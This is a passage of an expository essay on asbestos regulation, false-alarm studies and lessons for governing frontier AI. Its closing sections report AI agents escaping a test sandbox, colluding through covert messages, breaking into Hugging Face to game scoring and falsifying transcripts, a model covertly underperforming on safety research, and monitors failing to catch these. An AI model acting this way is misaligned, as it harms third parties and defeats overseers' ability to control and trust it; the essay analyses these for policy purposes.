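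Gee and Greenberg call this an early case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for evidence of no harm. Murray's mistake was slightly different, because he did have evidence of harm but assumed that cleaner factories were safe. Nobody could have known that in 1906, since the disease takes years to appear. By the time workers from the cleaner factories fell ill, conditions would have changed again and an employer could repeat the argument.

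The official inquiries that followed fit Gee and Greenberg's description better. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) reports that a 1910–11 survey of 40 asbestos workers found no sign of a serious hazard. The factory inspectors looked again in 1917, found no new evidence and took no action. North American insurers needed less proof, and *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that they began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918.

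Bartrip argues that historians have judged the inspectors with hindsight. The inspectors' remarks on asbestos were brief (in 1899, less than six lines of a 536-page report), and the industry employed only 3,762 people even in 1921. This is a fair defense of the failure to regulate asbestos in 1906, but a weaker one of the failure to investigate it, because tracing nine people from one room required no new science. Thomas Legge, the medical inspector who had examined the dust under a microscope for Deane, later wrote that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed".

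### Merewether and Price's survey

In February 1928 a Glasgow hospital was treating an asbestos worker whose scarred lungs had no other obvious cause. The Home Office asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, to find out whether the case was a coincidence. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) gives results for 363 workers, about a sixth of the people in Britain who worked with nearly pure asbestos. Merewether excluded another 11 he had examined because earlier jobs, such as mining, might have damaged their lungs.

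| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| Total | 363 | 95 | 26% |

(Gee and Greenberg give 66% for the longest-serving workers, which does not match the survey's own table.)

The overall figure of 26% is too high for the industry as a whole because Merewether deliberately examined many long-serving workers. After correcting for this, he estimated that just under one in eight workers had the disease. But he examined almost nobody who was too ill to work, so the survey missed many of the worst cases.

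The table also shows why the 1910–11 survey was so uninformative. In 1928, about 62% of the workforce had been in the industry for less than five years. A random sample of forty workers would have included only about five with asbestosis, and probably fewer in 1910, when the industry was younger.

Charles Price, an engineering inspector, found that weaving dry cloth without extractor fans produced about twice as much dust as spinning. Asbestosis became common after about five years in the dustier jobs, but only after about 15 in the less dusty ones, including spinning. Merewether and Price concluded that factories had to reduce dust below the level in the spinning rooms. They predicted the "almost total disappearance of the disease" as dust control improved.

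This was sound reasoning about asbestosis, but the survey had not looked for cancer. Merewether also excluded people who worked with mixtures containing asbestos, to isolate the effect of asbestos itself. That was good research design, but it left the government with no figures for a large group of exposed workers. The public health researcher David Ozonoff points out that the 1930 report still predicted a significant hazard wherever people created asbestos dust, including in shipbuilding.

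### What the 1931 regulations covered

The 1931 regulations required factories to remove dust "as far as practicable" with mechanical exhaust ventilation during listed processes, but set no numerical limit. The processes included crushing asbestos, making textiles and insulation, and sawing or grinding products dry during manufacture. Some processes, such as mixing, were exempt if a factory did them only occasionally and nobody spent more than eight hours a week on them.

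The rules were least clear about laggers, who insulated boilers and pipes with asbestos. They often mixed asbestos powder into a paste and sawed insulation to size, but they did this work on other companies' premises. The Factory Inspectorate wrote in 1967 that the rules did not apply to lagging, so for decades the rules did little to protect many of the most heavily exposed workers.

As late as 2014, the UK Supreme Court had to decide in *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* whether the rules covered only the asbestos industry. Percy McDonald had collected ash from Battersea power station between 1954 and 1959, and sometimes went into areas where laggers were working. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2012. The power company argued that the rules did not extend beyond the asbestos industry. Lord Kerr disagreed, because the rules listed processes and applied to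 any factory that used them. If he was right, the inspectors had been reading their own rules too narrowly.

They seldom enforced the rules even in asbestos factories. Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Britain set its first numerical limit on asbestos exposure in 1969, at two fibers per milliliter of air. A worker who breathed ten cubic meters of air during a shift could inhale 20 million fibers without the employer breaking the rule. The limit also didn't account for cancer, although most experts already accepted that asbestos caused it. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that about one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. Britain tightened the limit in the 1980s, after a television documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months.

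The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, after a similar delay. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected there between 1969 and 2030.

### American workplace limits

The US Public Health Service suggested a tentative limit on asbestos dust in 1938, but there was no general federal limit until 1971, when the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set one of 12 fibers per milliliter, averaged over a working day. OSHA cut the limit to 5 within months. It fell to 2 in 1976, 0.2 in 1986 and 0.1 in 1994, where it remains.

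These reductions saved lives. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at 2 fibers would cause 64 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 6.7 at 0.2 fibers and 3.4 at 0.1. Even 3.4 deaths per 1,000 is high for a legal exposure, but OSHA can require only what employers can feasibly achieve. In *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock*, a federal appeals court upheld the 1986 limit although OSHA considered the remaining risk significant. The court also found that OSHA had not justified a ban on spraying asbestos products. It was therefore easier for OSHA to require a tenfold cut in dust than to ban even one dangerous use of asbestos.

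### Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA

The EPA, unlike OSHA, could ban products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It began work on asbestos in 1979 and reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 it ordered a three-stage ban on almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided *Borel*, overturned most of the ban. The act required the EPA to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. Judge Jerry Smith reasoned that a ban is the most burdensome option, so the EPA had to show that none of the milder ones would be enough. He said the agency should have started with the mildest, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each in turn, but it had compared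 a ban only with no further regulation.

The EPA had skipped the intermediate options because it knew of no safe level of exposure. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The standard of proof was also stricter than in the leaded gasoline case, where the judges had asked only whether the EPA had a rational basis for acting.

Smith also objected that the EPA had refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the best available dust controls. This objection shows how an exposure limit can make a ban harder to justify. Suppose a ban costs $100 million and protects 10,000 workers who would otherwise spend their careers exposed to asbestos at the legal limit. Both figures are invented, but the death rates come from OSHA.

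| Limit already in force (fibers per milliliter) | Deaths the ban prevents | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | $160,000 |
| 0.2 | 67 | $1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 34 | $2.9 million |

This is reasonable if everyone obeys the limit, but if many employers ignore it, the calculation overstates how many lives the limit saves and understates how many more the ban would save.

Some of the EPA's figures were hard to defend. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning shingles would cost even more per life. But nearly three-quarters of the lives saved would come from banning brakes and similar products, at a much lower cost. The EPA had also counted only the lives saved by 2000, although most of the cancers prevented would have appeared later. Smith said this period was too short and that the agency should discount each life from the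 date of the illness, not the date of exposure. At 3% a year, a life saved 40 years from now counts as about 0.31 of a life today, so latency weakens the case for a ban much as it weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

The court's best argument was that substitutes for asbestos might also be dangerous. The EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would work properly in older cars designed for asbestos ones, despite evidence that they might cause more fatal crashes. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, and the EPA itself estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. The agency could have fixed this problem with more research. The court's demand that it rule out every milder option was much harder to meet, because the agency had to rule out each option for each product.

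The Fifth Circuit let the EPA keep its ban only on products that companies had already stopped making. After this defeat, the EPA did not try again to prohibit a chemical's use under the act (Rothschild, 2024). American asbestos consumption kept falling anyway, to about 15,000 tons in 2000, partly because manufacturers feared lawsuits.

### The 2016 amendment and the 2024 rule

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in June 2016. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the EPA must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency still has to consider costs and substitutes when choosing between measures, and it needs substantial evidence.

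In March 2024, the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos the United States still imported. The ban took effect after six months for aftermarket brakes and several smaller uses, and after two years for most sheet gaskets. Chemical plants that use asbestos diaphragms to make chlorine have at least five years to convert, and a company with several plants can take up to 12 years to convert the last one. The rule does not cover other types of asbestos or the large amounts already in buildings.

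In 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, said it would reconsider the rule, but dropped the idea that July. The chemical company Olin withdrew its lawsuit in May 2026. The remaining challenges failed on November 19 because the challengers had no right to sue. According to Gelman, the industry groups had addressed the question in one sentence, and the steelworkers' union had not identified any exposed members. Firefighters cited data showing they get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative.

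The rule was therefore fully in force in early December 2026, although the challengers could still seek further review. Nobody knows whether it would survive a challenge from someone with a right to sue. In September another panel of the same court struck down a similar EPA rule, which banned 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026). That panel also threw out the EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Fifth Circuit mentions the solvent decision in a footnote but declines to discuss what it means for future cases.

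### The argument for controlled use

Asbestos producers wanted governments to allow "controlled use", which let companies keep selling asbestos if they limited the dust. This was a serious argument. Merewether and Price had shown that less dust meant less disease, or at least later disease. By OSHA's estimates, lowering exposure from 2 fibers to 0.1 prevents about 95% of the cancer deaths. Asbestos also made brakes and buildings safer, and some substitutes were hazardous too. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw such a valuable material in all circumstances.

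The main objection to relying on exposure limits is that controls have to work for everyone who handles the product, for as long as it exists. A factory has an owner, fixed machinery and perhaps an inspector, but asbestos cement may stay in a building for 50 years before a plumber who doesn't know what it contains drills into it. Alice Hamilton had raised much the same objection to leaded gasoline when she asked how anyone could control the whole country.

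After France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada, a major producer, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that controlled use was a workable alternative. The WTO's appeals body ruled for France in 2001. It found that no one had shown that controlled use worked, and that builders and brake mechanics would still face a significant risk. It also ruled that a country could rely on a respected minority of scientists and did not have to quantify the risk. The EPA had lost in court in 1991 largely because it had not quantified the risk under milder options.

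Limits can also fail if they make people comfortable with using more of the product. If risk is proportional to exposure, halving each worker's exposure while doubling the number of workers exposed prevents no deaths. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* attributes a doubling of consumption in the 1960s and 1970s to the industry's claims of safe use. Japan tightened its controls in 1975, but its imports rose again in the late 1980s, according to *Experience of Japan in Achieving a Total Ban on Asbestos*. British imports grew from about 19,000 tons a year in the 1920s to more than 150,000 at their peak.

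The limits probably didn't cause much of this growth, since American consumption also rose for decades without a general federal limit. There is better evidence that regulation reassured people. In 1964 researchers presented a study of the regulated areas of Turner Brothers' factory in Rochdale and suggested that the hazards to life there might have been "completely eliminated", although too little time had passed for them to know.

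Controlled use is most plausible in chlorine plants, where trained workers handle asbestos at a small number of sites. The EPA's 2024 rule temporarily allows these plants to keep using asbestos. Until they convert to asbestos-free methods, they must keep exposure below 0.005 fibers per milliliter, a twentieth of OSHA's limit.

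## Whether three disasters are a fair guide to new technologies

Radium paint, leaded gasoline and asbestos are famous because the people who warned about them were right. Hardly anyone remembers warnings about products that turned out to be harmless. Anyone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that governments should always act sooner, because those cases leave out the false alarms.

The same problem affects any search for warning signs. Companies in all three industries disputed the evidence against them, but a company with a safe product would also dispute a false accusation. If both kinds of company issue a denial 90% of the time, a denial doesn't help us tell whether a product is dangerous. The three histories are good evidence of what firms and governments do once a hazard exists, but not of how often a new warning is correct.

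*Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, has the same bias. It belongs to the series that includes Gee and Greenberg's history of asbestos and Needleman and Gee's history of leaded gasoline. The agency's advisers on topics included the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that Irving Selikoff helped to found. The agency acknowledges that most of the cases are false negatives, in which nobody acted on an early warning. For the first volume, in 2001, the editors asked industry for examples of false positives, in which a government had acted against a danger that did not exist. They received none they considered suitable.

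### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, and more than a quarter appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), a list from an advocacy group, the American Council on Science and Health.

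Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
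| Critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The US government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism probably does not operate in people. The other three false positives were a vaccination campaign against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

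Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labeled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact. Some of their verdicts do look doubtful. The 28 risks they counted as real include monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe.

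The definition also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner count an alarm as false only once somebody has shown that the product is safe, the reverse of Robert Kehoe's position that leaded gasoline should be treated as safe until somebody proved it harmful. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be false positives, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. They will not all turn out that way, because later findings about PFOA partly support one of them, the claim that Teflon causes health problems.

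Counting only the alarms that led to regulation misses some of the harm that alarms cause. No government stopped giving the MMR vaccine, but British vaccination rates fell after a small study suggested a link with autism. Nuclear power is the most important disputed case. Critics blame excessive fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for America's dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that rising costs had already stopped most of the industry's growth, since by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors. That weakens the critics' argument, but it does not show that the later caution did no harm.

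Even classifying all 88 cases correctly would not show how often warnings are false, because the list contains only warnings that somebody had already dismissed. A fairer test would start with every prominent warning from some period and check later whether each proved true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did roughly this, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book. With about 30 years of hindsight, he judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners.

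### What a false alarm costs

A precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. This rare nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people.

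The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. Leaving side effects aside, if a vaccine could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile if the chance of another pandemic was above about 7%. The officials' real mistake may have been neglecting one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. The committee never properly discussed this middle option, and some members thought distributing the vaccine at that point would take too long.

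Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can correct over-regulation quickly. This was true of the swine flu threat, which took one winter to disprove, but not of food irradiation. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found adverse effects in animals, and did not approve further uses until the 1980s.

### Britain's Red Flag Acts

A British law of 1865 lasted even longer. It required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag (Lindsey, 2026, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*). The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

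Parliament had good reasons to worry. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons were using roads built for horses, and some had caused fatal accidents. One member described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. But carriage operators and railways had also lobbied for strict rules, and the law treated a one-ton car the same as a 14-ton engine. Parliament waited until 1896 to let light cars travel without an escort, at up to 14 miles an hour.

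Critics have long said that Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the law. Lindsey repeats the claim without trying to prove it, and it is probably exaggerated. Benz and Daimler introduced their gasoline engines in Germany in the 1880s, so for about 20 years the law mainly restrained steam vehicles. It held back the modern car for roughly ten years rather than thirty, unless steam cars would otherwise have developed into something much better.

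Howell's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* uses the red flag to argue against precautionary AI rules. Howell, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the lawmakers applied a remedy for runaway horses to a machine that was easier to control than a horse. On this view, AI regulators may also be guarding against the familiar dangers of older technologies.

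The Red Flag Acts became stricter than Parliament intended because vehicles got lighter, but rules can also become too weak as a technology changes. Lindsey's main example is a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost over $100 million. One projection put the cost of that much computing at $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million in less than a year and a half, and the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much computing.

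### Writers who compare AI with these products

The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reported a warning from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that AI in health care could resemble asbestos if done badly, because the harm might be widespread but not immediately apparent. As an example of a hidden fault, Zittrain described image software that identified a picture of a cat as guacamole, with 100% certainty, after students changed a few pixels. In a later chapter, he calls the use of answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". Such debt can turn out to be harmless, as it did with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked.

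Others use the comparison more polemically. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), Cory Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos we're shoveling into the walls" of society, arguing that every piece of AI-written code is a liability as well as a product. In *'They ban products, don't they?'*, Bjarnason answers the claim that nobody can ban progress by pointing out that AI models are products, and that governments eventually restricted asbestos and leaded gasoline. That is correct, but those restrictions took decades to arrive.

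Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the most developed comparison. Bogen's main concern is small harms that accumulate. For example, a hiring program that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower is harder to notice than one that rejects someone outright. Bogen admits that the analogy is imperfect, because a chemical stays the same, while a small change to an AI model can make it much more or less safe. Restricting systems that produce text and images also raises questions about free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

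Howell doubts that product-safety regulation suits AI. In an interview with AEI, Howell pointed out that no single company controls the whole chain of production, because developers may build on open-source software and other firms may adapt the finished model. Howell suggested that rules for managing shared resources might be a better starting point. Divided control is a real difficulty, but it is not unique to AI. Insulation contractors also cut and mixed asbestos products that other companies had made, and the court in *Borel* still held the manufacturers responsible.

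The right comparison for AI may depend on how it is used. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) likens AI to leaded gasoline when it causes harm as a side effect, to dynamite when it is a useful tool that can also serve as a weapon, and to mustard gas when its only purpose is destruction. Radium, lead and asbestos are precedents only for side effects, since none of them could help a malicious user attack someone, as dynamite could.

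### Documented and forecast harms

AI has already caused some harms. Amazon found that an experimental program for screening résumés was biased against women because it had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. People have used AI to fabricate intimate images of real individuals. In May 2026, stray AI agents apparently made unwanted edits to several wikis (Willison, 2026). Investigators can count cases like these and compare them with what would have happened otherwise, as Selikoff's team did with insulation workers.

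The largest harms feared from AI, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control, are still forecasts. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, and finding one is evidence of a hazard, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work. Because these events have not occurred, there are no victims to count, and the claims remain at the stage of suspicion even when experts make them.

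The histories of asbestos and lead are not evidence for or against such forecasts. The swine flu calculation shows why someone might act on them anyway, since a small probability is enough to justify acting if the possible loss is very large. But the flu officials could base their estimate on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### AI and the three products, feature by feature

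The last column shows how each difference affects the mechanisms that limited the older products, such as lawsuits, independent measurement and exposure limits.

| Feature | Radium, lead and asbestos | Frontier AI | Effect on the old mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Often years or decades | Often short for documented harms, unknown for gradual ones | Stronger where harm appears quickly |
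| Measurable dose | Yes | No agreed unit | Weaker |
| People exposed | Workers most heavily; with lead, almost everyone | Users, people whom AI systems assess, possibly everyone | Weaker |
| Reversibility | Disease often permanent; asbestos stays in buildings | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not downloaded ones | Stronger for hosted models, weaker for downloaded ones |
| Speed of change | Same substance for decades | New models within months | Weaker |
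| Benefits | Large but fairly specific | Potentially very broad | Weaker for bans |
| Number of makers | Few large producers | Few at the frontier, many firms adapting models | Stronger at the source, weaker downstream |
| Makers admit the hazard | Rarely | Often | Stronger for proving knowledge |

Penalties would be much more effective if harm appeared quickly, since the main weakness of the penalties DuPont faced was delay. A company whose AI system injures someone this year could face a claim while the same managers are still in charge. This advantage disappears for harms that build up slowly.

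The lack of a dose makes limits on AI hard to set. Regulators could cap radium in micrograms and asbestos in fibers, but an hour with a chatbot is not a comparable unit. Bogen points out that people can still disagree about risk even when the dose is measurable. Suppose 1,000 units of a chemical give 10% of people cancer. One unit each would cause 10,000 cancers among 100 million people if risk is proportional to dose, but none if there is a safe threshold above one unit. For a narrow AI system, investigators can often measure the harm directly, for example by comparing how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified men and women.

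Wide exposure makes it hard to find a comparison group, as it did with lead. Rapid change makes study harder still. Selikoff's team followed the same men for 20 years, but a study of an AI model could be out of date before it is published. Rapid change also allows new makers to catch up. Lindsey notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 3% of the computing specified in California's proposed threshold, yet on one test it outscored leading models only a few months older.

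When a technology has large benefits, banning it by mistake does more harm, which is the best reason to take the Red Flag Acts seriously. Large benefits are a much weaker argument against precautions that leave the product on sale, such as DuPont's incinerator.

The sharpest difference from the earlier cases is that AI developers publish warnings about their own products, whereas Sumner Simpson wanted people to hear less about asbestos. A developer that has published such warnings can hardly claim later that it did not know. But an admission is most convincing when it hurts the person making it, and warnings about powerful AI may also attract attention or investors. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* mentions speculation that leading companies want regulation to hold back their rivals. A developer could have such motives and still be right about the danger, so outsiders need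 to examine the evidence behind the warning.

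## Who holds the evidence about frontier AI hazards

The heads of AI companies have warned the public about their own products for years. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November 2026, collects many of these warnings. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but considers the risk from current models low.

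In its amended share prospectus of November 10, 2026, which the complaint cites, Anthropic also warned future shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. The warning was not entirely voluntary, because American securities law requires a company selling shares to list the important risks, but it was still far more candid than DuPont's reports to its investors about PFOA.

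In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write, "No industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI." They expect company lawyers to push for less candor, since the warnings could be used in court.

A general warning is much less useful than the evidence behind it. Many people could have said that asbestos dust was bad for the lungs before Edward Merewether's survey showed how common asbestosis was. For an AI model, the comparable evidence is test results, logs of what the model did and records of incidents. A company can issue the same warning before and after an alarming test, so no one can learn from the warning which model is dangerous or whether a repair worked.

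Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier AI hazards on their computers. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot test an unreleased one the way Clair Patterson sampled city air for lead.

### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carried out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

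| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–8 | The software store fails, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
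| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done, and Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in first. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret, although it might have kept quiet about its own role.

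OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The team that saw the warning signs in May had not made clear to the people who handled the July failure how important those signs were. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

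On August 26 OpenAI published its findings alongside *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had also made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so an AI company's records can be wrong even if nobody at the company has altered them.

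OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigators would cover, June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's systems, and the company's response. OpenAI described all three in its own account, but METR did not see that account before publication and did not check it. The embarrassing fact that staff had seen trouble in May therefore came from OpenAI, and no independent investigator has established who knew what.

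METR's staff also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every similar escape, whether it had restricted the METR inquiry, and how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley also sent 16 questions. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

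### The model that did worse safety work

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research, and about 16% when told it was research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

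The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some tasks, for example, involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The fault was that the model instead did poor work and concealed it. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during training but did not find the exact cause.

Its monitors mostly missed the behavior, which is not surprising. Astra failed 84% of the items even when it had no apparent objection, so any one failure looked ordinary. The pattern could be found only by comparing many tasks. By usual statistical standards, an investigator would need about 490 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 16% to 10%. The number needed in practice would be higher, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

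An outsider with no reason to suspect this fault probably would not have run such an experiment. OpenAI could have kept the result to itself, and probably nobody would have known to ask for it. The publication is good evidence that OpenAI discloses some embarrassing findings, but not that it discloses all of them. OpenAI also had a practical reason to look for this fault, since it relies on its models to do research.

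### What is public, what is private and what nobody has measured

| Subject | Public | Held by developers | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Published test results and outsiders' tests of released models | Results for unreleased models | Abilities that no test has brought out |
| Behavior | Examples and summaries that the company selects | Full logs and reasoning from internal use | Behavior when no monitor is running |
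| Incidents | Cases that companies, victims or reporters have disclosed | Internal incident records | The number that nobody noticed |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Broad estimates | Most of the detailed evidence | The exact share of the speed-up due to AI |

The number of incidents is especially hard to interpret because nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents attempted and how many incidents went unnoticed. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The November complaint, relying on press reports, describes companies investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible cases. Its examples include an OpenAI agent that got into an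 Australian government health database and an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

A company can also appear less safe because it monitors its models more closely. If one developer monitors all its agents and another monitors a tenth of them, the first may report ten times as many incidents even if their models are equally safe. This gives companies a reason not to look for problems, as American chemical law once did for DuPont.

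Investigators can estimate how many incidents monitors miss by staging some and counting how many are caught. In a hypothetical example, if monitors catch 30 of 100 staged cases of misbehavior and have flagged 60 real incidents, the true number is probably about 200, provided the staged cases are as easy to catch as the real ones. Outsiders have begun to test the companies' monitors. METR's *Updates* lists three-week exercises at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, both of which found new weaknesses.

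### System cards and risk reports

The most familiar public source of evidence about a model's hazards is the system card, a report the developer publishes with the model. It describes the model's tests, abilities and known faults. The developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much detail to include. Outside testers contribute to some cards, but they often see the model only shortly before release.

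Testing a finished model comes too late for some hazards. The Hugging Face attack involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, would gain work from the deeper access it recommends, but the dates support its argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company paused internal access to another model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

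A system card would not have prevented U.S. Radium from altering the Drinker report, because a system card is also a company's own version of the evidence. U.S. Radium gave its version to the New Jersey labor department, which needed someone who had read the original.

Anthropic has had METR review some of its risk reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models as a group. The February 2026 report concluded that automated AI research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

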